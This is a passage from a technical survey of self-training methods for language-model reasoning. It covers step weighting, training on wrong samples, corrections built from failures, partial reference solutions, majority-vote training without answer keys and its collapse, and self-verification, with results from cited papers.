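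Some proposed repairs limit what the self-teacher controls. RLSD, as described in *DemoPSD* (2026), uses the self-teacher only to set the size of each update, so that the student doesn't pick up clues from a solution it won't have. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) raises the more basic concern that finding a mistake can itself take reasoning, which a self-teacher doesn't do if it only assigns probabilities to existing text.

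### Checking the knowledge behind each step

All of these weights measure support for the answer, so none reliably separates a sound solution from one that reaches the answer by luck. Li and Zhang propose *K-STaR*, which also takes into account the facts and rules a solution uses.

The model first lists the knowledge it needs for a question as numbered units, such as "addition is used to combine regular pay and overtime pay". It writes five such lists per question and ten solutions for each list, labelling every step with the units it uses. The program keeps the list that most often leads to the right answer and discards solutions with wrong answers. It then scores each remaining solution by how often its units, and the transitions between them, appear in the correct solutions. For a solution whose labels form a chain of z units, the score is

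r = [Σ r(unit) + Σ r(transition)] / (2z − 1),

where each r on the right is a count divided by the largest count of its kind. The model trains on up to three of the highest-scoring solutions per question.

Suppose ten solutions to the bakery problem reach the answer 8. Eight of them multiply, subtract and halve, and the other two use only the lucky subtraction. If the model labels the lucky subtraction as a separate unit, the lucky solutions score 2/8 = 0.25 and the sound ones score 1. But if it gives both subtractions the same label, the lucky solutions score 1, because they consist entirely of the most common unit, and the sound ones score only 0.92. The check therefore depends on how accurately the model labels its steps, and it can favour a short solution that leaves steps out.

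With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the knowledge scores to the answer check raised accuracy on GSM8K from 57.1% to 62.7%. The average over four datasets rose from 66.7% to 72.3%, compared with 69.8% for ReST-EM with step scores. Using the knowledge scores without the answer check gave an average of 64.8%, so the two checks complement each other.

The earlier calculation suggests that yes-or-no questions should benefit most, because the answer check is weakest there. But the gain on StrategyQA, a yes-or-no dataset, was 5.3 points, about the same as on the other datasets. Li and Zhang measured accuracy but did not count the flawed solutions removed, so the gain may partly come from a more uniform style. Rewarding common patterns also reduces variety. Over five rounds on commonsense questions, the share of near-duplicate solutions rose from 18% to 42%, while accuracy levelled off after the third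 round.

### When the finer weights repay their cost

The compute used to estimate step values could instead generate more solutions. Suppose we sample eight solutions of eight steps each and draw four continuations after every step. The continuations contain about as many tokens as 112 complete solutions. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.05, eight solutions have a 34% chance of including a right answer, while adding 112 more raises the chance to 99.8%. For hard problems, sampling more solutions is therefore the better use of compute. Step values make more sense when right answers are plentiful but many solutions contain mistakes or wasted steps, and when solutions are short enough that continuations take little compute. The results so far support using step values for small models on mathematics but give little reason to use them for programming.

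Answer probabilities take little compute, so whether to use them depends mainly on the type of answer. They are worth trying for free text, where exact matching would reject a good paraphrase. They add little to a pass-or-fail grade when a program can check the answer.

Self-teachers offer the largest savings but are also the riskiest option. They suit a model that will be used on the same narrow set of tasks it was trained on, particularly if failures produce informative error messages. Current evidence suggests that GRPO is safer for a model that reasons at length about varied problems. Anyone using a self-teacher should test the model on types of problem absent from training and treat a sharp fall in solution length as a warning.

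If lucky answers are the main concern, a sensible first step is to read a hundred accepted solutions. If nearly all of them are sound, there are few flaws for a finer weighting to remove. If a third are unsound, as in the example after one round of filtering, checking the reasoning itself is more likely to help than measuring more finely what led to the answer.

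## Learning from wrong trajectories and unsolved problems

Filtering discards all failed attempts, along with whatever they reveal about the model's usual mistakes. If a model makes 32 attempts at a problem with a solve rate of 0.6, filtering removes about 13 of them. On a problem the model never solves, filtering removes all 32, and the problem drops out of training.

A weak model can lose most of its training problems when only correct solutions are kept. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH and kept one correct solution per problem, if there was one. Llama-3.1-8B solved 3,497 problems and Gemma-2-2B only 1,295, so Gemma had no solution to train on for more than four fifths of the problems.

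If the model sometimes solves a problem, training can make its failed attempts less likely or compare them with a successful one. If the model never solves the problem, the program first has to find a correct solution.

### How a negative weight spreads probability

A negative trajectory weight reverses the usual update, lowering the sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability and raising every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose a model has worked out that 16 rolls remain in the bakery problem and has three ways to continue. The table shows the probabilities after one update of step size 1, treating each continuation as a single token.

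| Continuation | Before | After weight −1 on "answer 16" | After weight +1 on "take half of 16" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 16 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Take half of 16 (right) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Solve 2x = 16 (right) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Penalising the wrong continuation raises both right ones. Rewarding one right continuation raises it further but lowers the other.

Over many fresh samples, the two approaches have the same average effect because only the difference between the weights of right and wrong samples matters, but their noise differs. When only right samples count, the balance between the two right continuations depends on which one the model happens to sample, so random drift can eliminate one of them. In this example, every update from wrong samples alone raises the probability of both.

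Ruling out one wrong answer helps little if many others remain. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.05 and 95 wrong tokens have 0.01 each. Penalising one wrong token raises the right token's probability only to 0.052, while rewarding the right token raises it to 0.12. The kind of error matters too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger training signal than random wrong answers.

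Negative weights can also damage the model, because a log-probability can fall without limit. Repeated updates against a fixed set of wrong texts can keep distorting the model long after those texts have become improbable. Fresh sampling reduces this risk, since improbable texts seldom appear in the next batch.

### TRICE

An early method for language models tied the size of the negative weight to the model's accuracy. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, introduced TRICE, which stores one solution for every training problem. The first stored solution can come from rationalization. Training then repeats four steps:

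1. Take a batch of problems and sample one new solution to each from the current model.
2. If the new solution is right, store it in place of the old one.
3. If it is wrong, keep the old one.
4. Train on the stored solutions that are right, and skip any problem that doesn't have one yet.

The acceptance rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of techniques for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample directly. Here the target, as in ReST-EM, is the model's own distribution restricted to right solutions. The standard formula accepts a new solution with probability

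min(1, P(answer | new solution) / P(answer | stored solution)).

Each solution either reaches the correct answer or doesn't, so each of the two probabilities is either 0 or 1. A correct solution is always accepted, and a wrong one never replaces a correct one.

If the model's solve rate on a problem is p, a stored solution lasts 1/p visits on average, or 20 visits when p is 0.05. Hard problems therefore stay in training with the same weight as easy ones, and TRICE approximately maximises the logarithm of the solve rate. However, solutions to hard problems may come from a much older version of the model.

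This basic version doesn't use wrong samples. A second version adds a control variate, which reduces the update's noise without changing its average, like the baseline in REINFORCE. It subtracts β · ∇ log π(new solution) from each problem's update, where β is the share of correct new solutions among the other problems in the batch.

If the new solution is right, its weight becomes 1 − β. If it is wrong, its weight is −β and the stored solution's weight is 1. At an accuracy of 0.2, a right sample has weight 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. At 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. So a model that is usually right learns mostly from its mistakes, and the noise shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 1.

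Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M. They trained only a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors placed before the question, and left the model's own parameters fixed. The table shows the GSM8K results.

| Method | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, most common of 40 answers | Training problems with a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 53.5% | 60.1% | 80.2% |
| TRICE, basic | 72.8% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
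| TRICE with control variate | 74.7% | 82.3% | 98.8% |
| Filtering, four fresh samples per problem | 77.9% | 87.0% | not given |

TRICE beat STaR by 21 points, but filtering with fresh samples did better than TRICE without a memory or negative weights. Much of STaR's deficit therefore probably comes from training for many steps on one fixed set of solutions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, STaR's training loss fell so low that the model was reproducing its stored solutions almost word for word.

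TRICE averaged 72.8% on those tasks, compared with 64.6% for filtering and 62.0% for STaR. The control variate accounted for 5.0 points of that average and 1.9 points of TRICE's score on GSM8K. These gains are the direct evidence that wrong samples helped.

### Training on wrong samples alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the updates from right and wrong samples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set with eight samples per problem. One version used only the right samples, with weight 1, and another used only the wrong ones, with weight −1. A third used both but cut the weight of right samples to 0.1.

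| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Right samples only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, right samples at 0.1 | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model trained only on its incorrect samples nearly matched GRPO on pass@1, and its pass@256 was no lower than the original model's. Training only on correct samples lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points. The pass@256 differences on AIME are small, given that each problem is worth 3.3 points, but the pattern on MATH is clear. The entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its starting level when training used only incorrect samples and fell quickly when it used only correct ones.

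All three versions have the same average direction when the samples are fresh, so their differences must have another source. One likely source is the drift among right answers described above. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates on each batch, and repeated updates toward the same few right solutions can concentrate probability on them.

With Qwen3-4B in its direct-answer mode, training on right samples did not improve the model and lowered its pass@k on MATH. Training on wrong samples raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%. The untrained model already scored 94.5% in thinking mode, so training mostly made an existing ability available in direct-answer mode. Zhu and colleagues recommend reducing the weight on right samples for models with a strong prior, such as Qwen, and tested no other family.

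### Training on right samples alone

A second comparison from 2025 was more favorable to training on correct samples. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a large collection of math problems, with four samples per problem. The table gives the average accuracy on three math tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
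|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Right samples only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Right samples only, corrected for staleness | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, weights 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

The staleness correction gives each token an importance weight and caps that weight. With this correction, training on correct samples alone came within a point of GRPO on both models. It also raised accuracy faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but then entropy fell too low for the model to find many new solutions, and GRPO overtook this method.

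To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the training data one at a time on the Llama model. This version of REINFORCE has no baseline, so when all four samples for a problem are wrong, each has weight −1, and the update makes all of them less likely without a right sample to make more likely. Removing these groups improved training accuracy the most. Removing groups in which every sample was right had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it doesn't train on problems with no right sample.

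One of their variants is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It subtracts each group's average grade, which also gives an all-wrong group zero weight, but it did not improve training accuracy. The ablation measured only training accuracy on one model, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

Zhu and colleagues did train on all-wrong groups, apparently without harm, but their model started from a much higher accuracy and had eight attempts per problem. If every problem had that model's average starting solve rate on MATH, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain only wrong samples. With the Llama model's starting average and four attempts, 57% of groups would. Solve rates actually vary between problems, so the first figure is much too low, but all-wrong groups must still have been far more common for Llama. Negative weights are therefore safest on problems that the model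 sometimes solves, and GRPO already restricts them to those problems.

### Corrections built from the model's own mistakes

A negative weight makes a whole failed attempt less likely without showing where it went wrong. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes TAPO, a method that turns failed attempts into worked corrections. TAPO gives the model the problem, one of its wrong solutions and one of its right ones. The model identifies the first serious error, then writes a new solution by copying the wrong one up to and including that error, pointing out the mistake and continuing correctly to the answer.

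TAPO adds up to four corrections per problem to ordinary GRPO training, but only if at least two of the eight samples are right and at least four are wrong. It therefore can't help with problems the model never solves. It compares the corrections with one another, so those that reach the right answer get positive weights and the others get negative weights. It also reduces the weight of tokens to which the model assigns unexpectedly low probability.

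Before this training, Huang and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to write corrections, using 45,000 examples. The table shows pass@1 after about 500 steps. OPSD is the self-teacher method from the previous section.

| Test | Before | GRPO | OPSD | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.7% | 52.9% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.8% | 46.9% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 14.4% | 28.8% | 24.2% | 31.5% |

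Most of TAPO's lead over GRPO comes from the 2024 AIME. Without the preliminary stage, TAPO still led on that exam by 8.5 points but fell slightly behind GRPO on the other two. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but TAPO used more computation because it generated extra text at each step.

Training on corrections risks teaching the model to make mistakes, because each correction contains a mistake and a positive weight makes it more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections lowered accuracy on all three exams, for example from 31.7% to 30.6% on the 2024 AIME. TAPO's comparison within the group may avoid this problem. The weights in a group add up to zero, so anything all the corrections share, such as making an error first, gets little net reinforcement.

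Measurements of the trained models are consistent with this. A larger model judged how each trained model reached its right answers on problems of intermediate difficulty. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, 50.4% of the TAPO model's right answers came without self-correction, compared with 28.0% for the GRPO model. When the TAPO model corrected itself, it succeeded somewhat more often than the GRPO model on every exam.

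A related method, CIPO, also trains a model to correct failed attempts. *Learning from Failures* (2026) reports that CIPO beat GRPO on mathematics and programming.

### Finding a first solution

The simplest remedy for an unsolved problem is to sample more. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, tested this during GRPO training of Qwen3-4B. Whenever all eight samples for a problem failed, they drew eight more. This produced a correct solution for only 32.5% of the failed groups, about what one would expect if each new sample had just under a 5% chance of being correct.

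Independent samples also tend to repeat the same errors. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 47% of wrong answers on a set of 500 mathematics problems repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. On a set of short programming tasks, over three quarters of failed programs produced exactly the same failing test output as an earlier attempt.

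#### Showing part of a reference solution

If the dataset includes a worked solution, the program can show the model the beginning and let it write the rest. The model still fails if it sees too little of the solution, but showing too much makes the result harder to learn from, because most of the text is then something the model would not have written itself.

Wang and colleagues make this trade-off precise. Their ideal training text is the model's own output restricted to right solutions. The program keeps a continuation if it is right and otherwise uses the full reference r. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting solutions and the ideal is

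log(p/π(r)) − d · S + (1 − d) · log(1 − d).

Here p is the solve rate, and d is the probability that the model finishes correctly but differently from the reference. S is the surprisal of the hidden part of the reference, the negative logarithm of its probability given what the model has seen. The first term doesn't depend on the cut-off, and the last term is never below about −0.37, so the best cut-off is close to the one that maximizes d · S.

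Suppose the whole reference has a surprisal of 100. With none of it shown, the model might succeed 1% of the time, so the product of the success rate and the hidden surprisal is 1. With half of the surprisal shown, the model might succeed 30% of the time, and the product is 15. With three quarters shown, it might succeed 50% of the time, but the product falls to 12.5. Of these three cut-offs, showing half is the best, even though showing three quarters gives a higher success rate.

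Estimating d for every cut-off of every problem would take too many samples, so their method, ARG, learns one set of preferences for all problems. It tries a few cut-offs, scores each success by the fraction of the surprisal left for the model to write, and then chooses high-scoring cut-offs more often. It replaces up to four of the eight failed samples with correct ones, so that GRPO can compare correct and failed samples. For Qwen3-8B, ARG at first mostly left a quarter of the surprisal for the model to write, then shifted toward half as the model improved.

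The table compares ways of handling all-wrong groups with Qwen3-4B. Pass@12 is the average over five competitions with 30 problems each.

| Treatment of all-wrong groups | Pass@12 |
|---|---|
| Ignore them (GRPO) | 64.0% |
| Insert the reference solution | 56.7% |
| Draw eight more samples | 60.0% |
| Continue from part of the reference (ARG) | 67.3% |

ARG found a correct continuation for 66.0% of the failed groups, about twice as many as extra sampling did, and it solved five more test problems than GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, it solved 11 more than GRPO. BREAD, an earlier method that also uses the start of the reference, came within one problem of ARG on the smaller model and within four on the larger.

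Extra sampling surprisingly ended below plain GRPO, even though it added only correct solutions that the model had written itself. The gap is six problems out of 150 and could be noise. Inserting whole references did worse, which fits the argument that text very different from the model's own is hard to learn from. ARG's references come from outside the model, so it isn't strictly self-training.

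#### Remembering the last attempt

When a problem has no reference solution, the result of the last attempt can still guide the next one. LEAF, the method from Chen and colleagues, puts the model's previous answer in the prompt, along with the verdict and any error messages from the failed tests, and the model then revises its answer. The program clears this history after every five attempts so that the model doesn't keep revising one bad approach.

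When the prompt included the model's previous wrong answer, the model repeated it 62.8% of the time without feedback on whether it was correct, and 35.9% of the time with that feedback. Chen and colleagues excluded multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which a model could solve by eliminating the options it had already tried.

Given 24 attempts per problem, Qwen3-8B solved 80.8% of problems with LEAF and 77.4% with independent sampling, across four sets of mathematics, programming and science problems. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solved 84.5% with LEAF and 78.2% with independent sampling. LEAF matched independent sampling's final result with about a quarter as many attempts, but each attempt took 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation, so it needed roughly half the computation overall.

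The model won't have this memory on a new problem, so LEAF then trains it to work without the memory. The self-teacher is a copy of the model with a helpful memory in its prompt.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions from LEAF | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| GRPO | 63.1% | 60.4% |
| LEAF | 64.7% | 63.0% |

These are averages over new problems of the same kinds as those in training. Fine-tuning on the correct answers that LEAF had found, rewritten to remove references to earlier attempts, left both models slightly worse than before. Finding a correct solution is therefore only part of the task, because its wording may still differ from what the model would write given only the problem. The warnings about self-teachers in the previous section also apply here. Qwen3-8B ran with thinking disabled, and the tests did not include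 unfamiliar problem types.

Partial guidance is the better-supported choice for a dataset with worked solutions. Memory suits problems with informative feedback, especially programming. Extra sampling needs neither worked solutions nor informative feedback, but it works best when the solve rate is low and not close to zero.

### When wrong answers from a stronger model help

*Shape of Thought* appears to contradict the case for filtering. Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned small models on solutions from Gemma-2-27B-IT that all ended in wrong answers, and the models often improved. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 594 solutions, it reached 59% on GSM8K with wrong solutions, 58% with correct ones and 39% with human-written ones.

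The small advantage of wrong solutions over right ones there isn't reliable, because the two sets also differed in difficulty. The wrong solutions came from the few problems that the larger model sometimes failed, while the right ones came from a random selection. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, right solutions were clearly better. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Even 16% is higher than the 6% it scored before training, when its prompt included four worked examples.

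Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions from the 27-billion-parameter model and found only minor problems in six. A model can still learn how to set up a counting problem from a solution that sets it up correctly but then makes an arithmetic error. They also read ten solutions with right answers and found faulty reasoning in four.

The wrong solutions were also closer to what the small models would write. Gemma-2-2B's initial loss was 0.58 on them and 0.86 on the human solutions. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, training on the paraphrases gave 20% on a 500-problem MATH test, compared with 17% for the originals.

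Closeness alone isn't enough, however. In another experiment, the larger model deliberately wrote nonsense solutions with invented formulas. Gemma-2-2B's initial loss on these was just as low, at 0.59, but training on them gave 8%, below the untrained model's 12%. Training on a mix of one quarter nonsense and three quarters right solutions gave 18%, compared with 23% for right solutions alone. The valid steps must therefore have supplied much of the benefit.

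*Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports a similar result with long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved greatly after training only on solutions with wrong answers, but it remained 5–10% behind the same model trained on solutions with correct answers. The wrong solutions often contained useful habits, such as checking a step or trying another approach.

If a model trains on its own fresh wrong samples with weight 1, the average update is the gradient of the failure rate, 1 − p, so the first step lowers the solve rate, p. This calculation doesn't apply to a stronger model's solutions, which come from a different distribution and can contain steps that the weaker model rarely writes.

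Chandra and colleagues tested models on their own solutions, and the appendix gives the results. The table shows the highest accuracy each model reached on the 500-problem MATH test during training.

| Model | Untrained | Own wrong solutions | Own right solutions | Human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13% | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 55% | 56% |

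Each model scored higher after training on its own correct solutions than on its own wrong ones. Training on wrong solutions still improved somewhat on the untrained model, which may come from learning the expected format. With four worked examples in the prompt, untrained Gemma scored 17% and untrained Llama 19%, so training on their own wrong solutions helped little or no more than adding examples to the prompt.

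## Training without an answer key, and what an answer check misses

Most of the methods described so far rely on an answer key or unit tests. Many problems have neither, so researchers have tried grading samples with the output of models instead. The grade can come from the answer that most samples agree on, the probabilities the model assigns to its own text, the model's rating of a finished solution, or agreement with other models. All of these sometimes mark a wrong answer as right, and training can then make the mistake more common.

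### Majority vote

Majority voting samples several answers to a problem and labels the most common one as correct. With two possible answers and five samples, the label is correct when at least three samples are correct.

| Solve rate | Right label, 5 votes | Right label, 33 votes | Factor on ∇p, 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% | above 99.9% | +0.79 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 88% | +0.30 |
| 0.4 | 32% | 12% | −0.30 |
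| 0.2 | 6% | below 0.1% | −0.79 |

The last column shows the effect of training on the same five samples, with weight 1 for those in the majority and 0 for the rest. At a solve rate of 0.6, a right sample is in the majority if at least two of the other four are right, which has probability 0.82. A wrong sample is in the majority with probability 0.52. The average update is the difference times ∇p, or 0.30 · ∇p. At a solve rate of 0.4, the sign flips and training lowers the solve rate. With an answer key, the factor would be 1 in every row.

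With more than two possible answers, the vote can succeed even when the model solves the problem less than half the time. If the right answer has probability 0.3 and seven wrong ones have 0.1 each, a vote over many samples nearly always picks the right one. But if one wrong answer has probability 0.4 and the right answer still has 0.3, that wrong answer nearly always wins.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the majority answer to a problem never changes, repeated training on that problem moves the model toward always giving the answer it preferred at the start, right or wrong. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for agreeing with the majority and subtracts β times the divergence from a reference model. Training each round to its optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that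 starts with a probability of 0.60 would reach 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that the model converges on its initial preference.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. Training only strengthened the model's first preference in 22 cases, and in the other three it changed whether the most likely answer was right.

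### Early gains, then collapse

Across a large training set, majority voting at first helps much more than its effect on single problems would suggest, since on a single problem it should help only if the model is already mostly right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with 32 answers per problem, rewarding each answer that matched the majority. They used three training sets and tested on three other sets of competition problems. With each training set, the model's average accuracy peaked at about double the original model's. On two of the training sets, this peak matched the peak from training with an answer key. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the key-trained model's final performance.

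On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. At the same time, agreement among the samples and divergence from the original model both jumped. The model was now producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives one answer always agrees with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) shows an earlier stage of the failure, in which a model works through a problem correctly and then writes "0" as its final answer.

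Better settings postpone the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. He et al. tuned four training settings for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but even with the most stable combination, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training on majority votes failed for every model it tested except one already specialised in mathematics.

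Several measures delay the failure:

- **Stopping early.** Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with its answers and stopped when accuracy on that part peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step.
- **Fixing the labels.** They also took all the votes from the original model before training. The labels then couldn't follow the model toward a single answer, and training stayed stable with about the same accuracy.
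- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse for three passes and came close to training on the full set with a key. Choosing problems by the size of the majority worked as well as choosing them by true solve rate, and needs no key.
- **Rephrasing the question.** *Co-rewarding* compares answers across two wordings of the same problem. This stayed stable in tests where three other self-generated rewards collapsed.

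Very small training sets also avoid collapse. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer per problem. Every sample then agrees, the weights become zero and training effectively stops. This makes voting fairly safe for adapting a model to a short list of unlabelled questions, though the gains over taking a vote with the original model were limited.

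Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longest to collapse under majority-vote training also gained most from training with an answer key. The time to collapse can therefore be a useful predictor, as measuring it required no labels and took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

### Why wrong labels do little harm at first

In one of He and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems. After 100 training steps it was wrong on all of them, but the model's scores on two other sets of competition problems had improved.

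Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. All problems in a batch update the same parameters. They found that with 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore hardly affects its own problem, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels move the parameters in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the batch size, while the effect that correct labels share grows in proportion to the batch size itself. A batch 100 times larger therefore improves the ratio of signal to error about tenfold.

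To test this, they graded one set of samples from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in several ways and measured the cosine similarity between each resulting update and the update from an answer key. The method corrects for sampling noise, so estimates can slightly exceed the usual maximum of 1.

| Source of the grades | Grades that differ from the key | Cosine with the key's update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
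| Key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Key with errors that favour short answers | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Key with more errors of that type | 31.4% | −0.13 |

In the last two rows, the errors are the longest right answers marked wrong and the shortest wrong answers marked right. The second and third rows have the same error rate but very different effects. For majority voting, the estimated cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 on all five models tested.

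The same mechanism can correct mistakes on problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a 500-problem test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

Training with an answer key still gave better results than training with voting. On the full test, the majority answer among 64 samples was correct on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training with voting, and 84.5% after training with a key. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 points with a key. Voting therefore mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt.

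These runs lasted only 20 steps, so they don't contradict the collapse seen in longer ones. If a model answers "0" to every problem, it makes the same error on all of them, and a larger batch doesn't cancel it. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors accumulated from step to step slightly faster than they would in a random walk. They disagree with Shafayat and colleagues about fixed labels, which in their measurements reproduced far less of the update an answer key would give than fresh votes did. Fixed labels may be safer over a long run and less effective over a short one, but nobody has compared the two methods at both lengths on the same model.

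### Confidence in the answer and in the reasoning

A model's token probabilities provide a grade without voting. But when He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards, they found that some confidence measures reward odd behaviour.

Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made solutions too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Rewarding self-certainty, which measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, led to a slower decline, about as fast as with majority voting. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, training with self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps, even on the mathematics model that had stayed stable with majority voting.

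Agreement on the answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning is correct, since right answers often come from wrong reasoning. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures confidence in the reasoning too. Its method, CORE-PO, asks the model whether its reasoning is correct and records the probability the model gives to "true", either for the whole text or averaged over its statements. CORE-PO multiplies this by a similar probability for the answer, then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two solutions. The table gives accuracy when each model writes its single most likely solution.

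| Model and training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer agreement | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CORE-PO | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 90.0% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer agreement | 91.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 49.6% |
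| Qwen2.5-7B, CORE-PO | 91.3% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 49.6% |

CORE-PO beat answer agreement by 1.2 to 3.2 points on ARC-Challenge and GPQA, which are multiple-choice science tests. On the two mathematics tests, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 1.1. One would expect this pattern if confidence in the reasoning helps by removing lucky guesses, which are more common when there are only a few options.

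### When checking is easier than solving

Asking a model to judge its own solutions can only help if it judges better than it solves. This can happen in Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section. Four numbers, four operations and all possible brackets give up to 7,680 expressions to search, but checking one takes three calculations.

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument by treating reasoning as a path through a network of valid steps. To check a path, a model only needs to confirm that each link exists, and it can check all the links at once. Finding a path requires search. They prove that a transformer of fixed depth can check a path in a single pass but, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, can't always find one.

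The proof assumes that the checker can identify valid steps. A model that has learned a false rule will use it when solving and accept it when checking. Checking is also no easier than answering when there are no steps to follow. For example, checking a person's date of birth from memory requires the same knowledge as recalling it.

For this reason, repeating a check helps only if its mistakes vary. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. After one check, 25% of the accepted solutions are right. If solutions must pass five independent checks, 96% of the accepted ones are right. But if the check accepts the same solutions every time, both right and wrong, the figure stays at 25%.

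Self-Verified Distillation, the filter from Lee and Liang discussed earlier, uses three checks. In the first, the model reads a solution, guesses what question it answers and compares the guess with the real question. The second looks for factual and logical errors, and the third judges overall correctness. With five runs of each check, the filter raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on two mathematics tests by 8.4 points. Asking the model five times whether the solution was correct instead raised it by 4.9 points. The three-part filter makes up to 20 calls per solution, so some of its advantage could come from extra computation.

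| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

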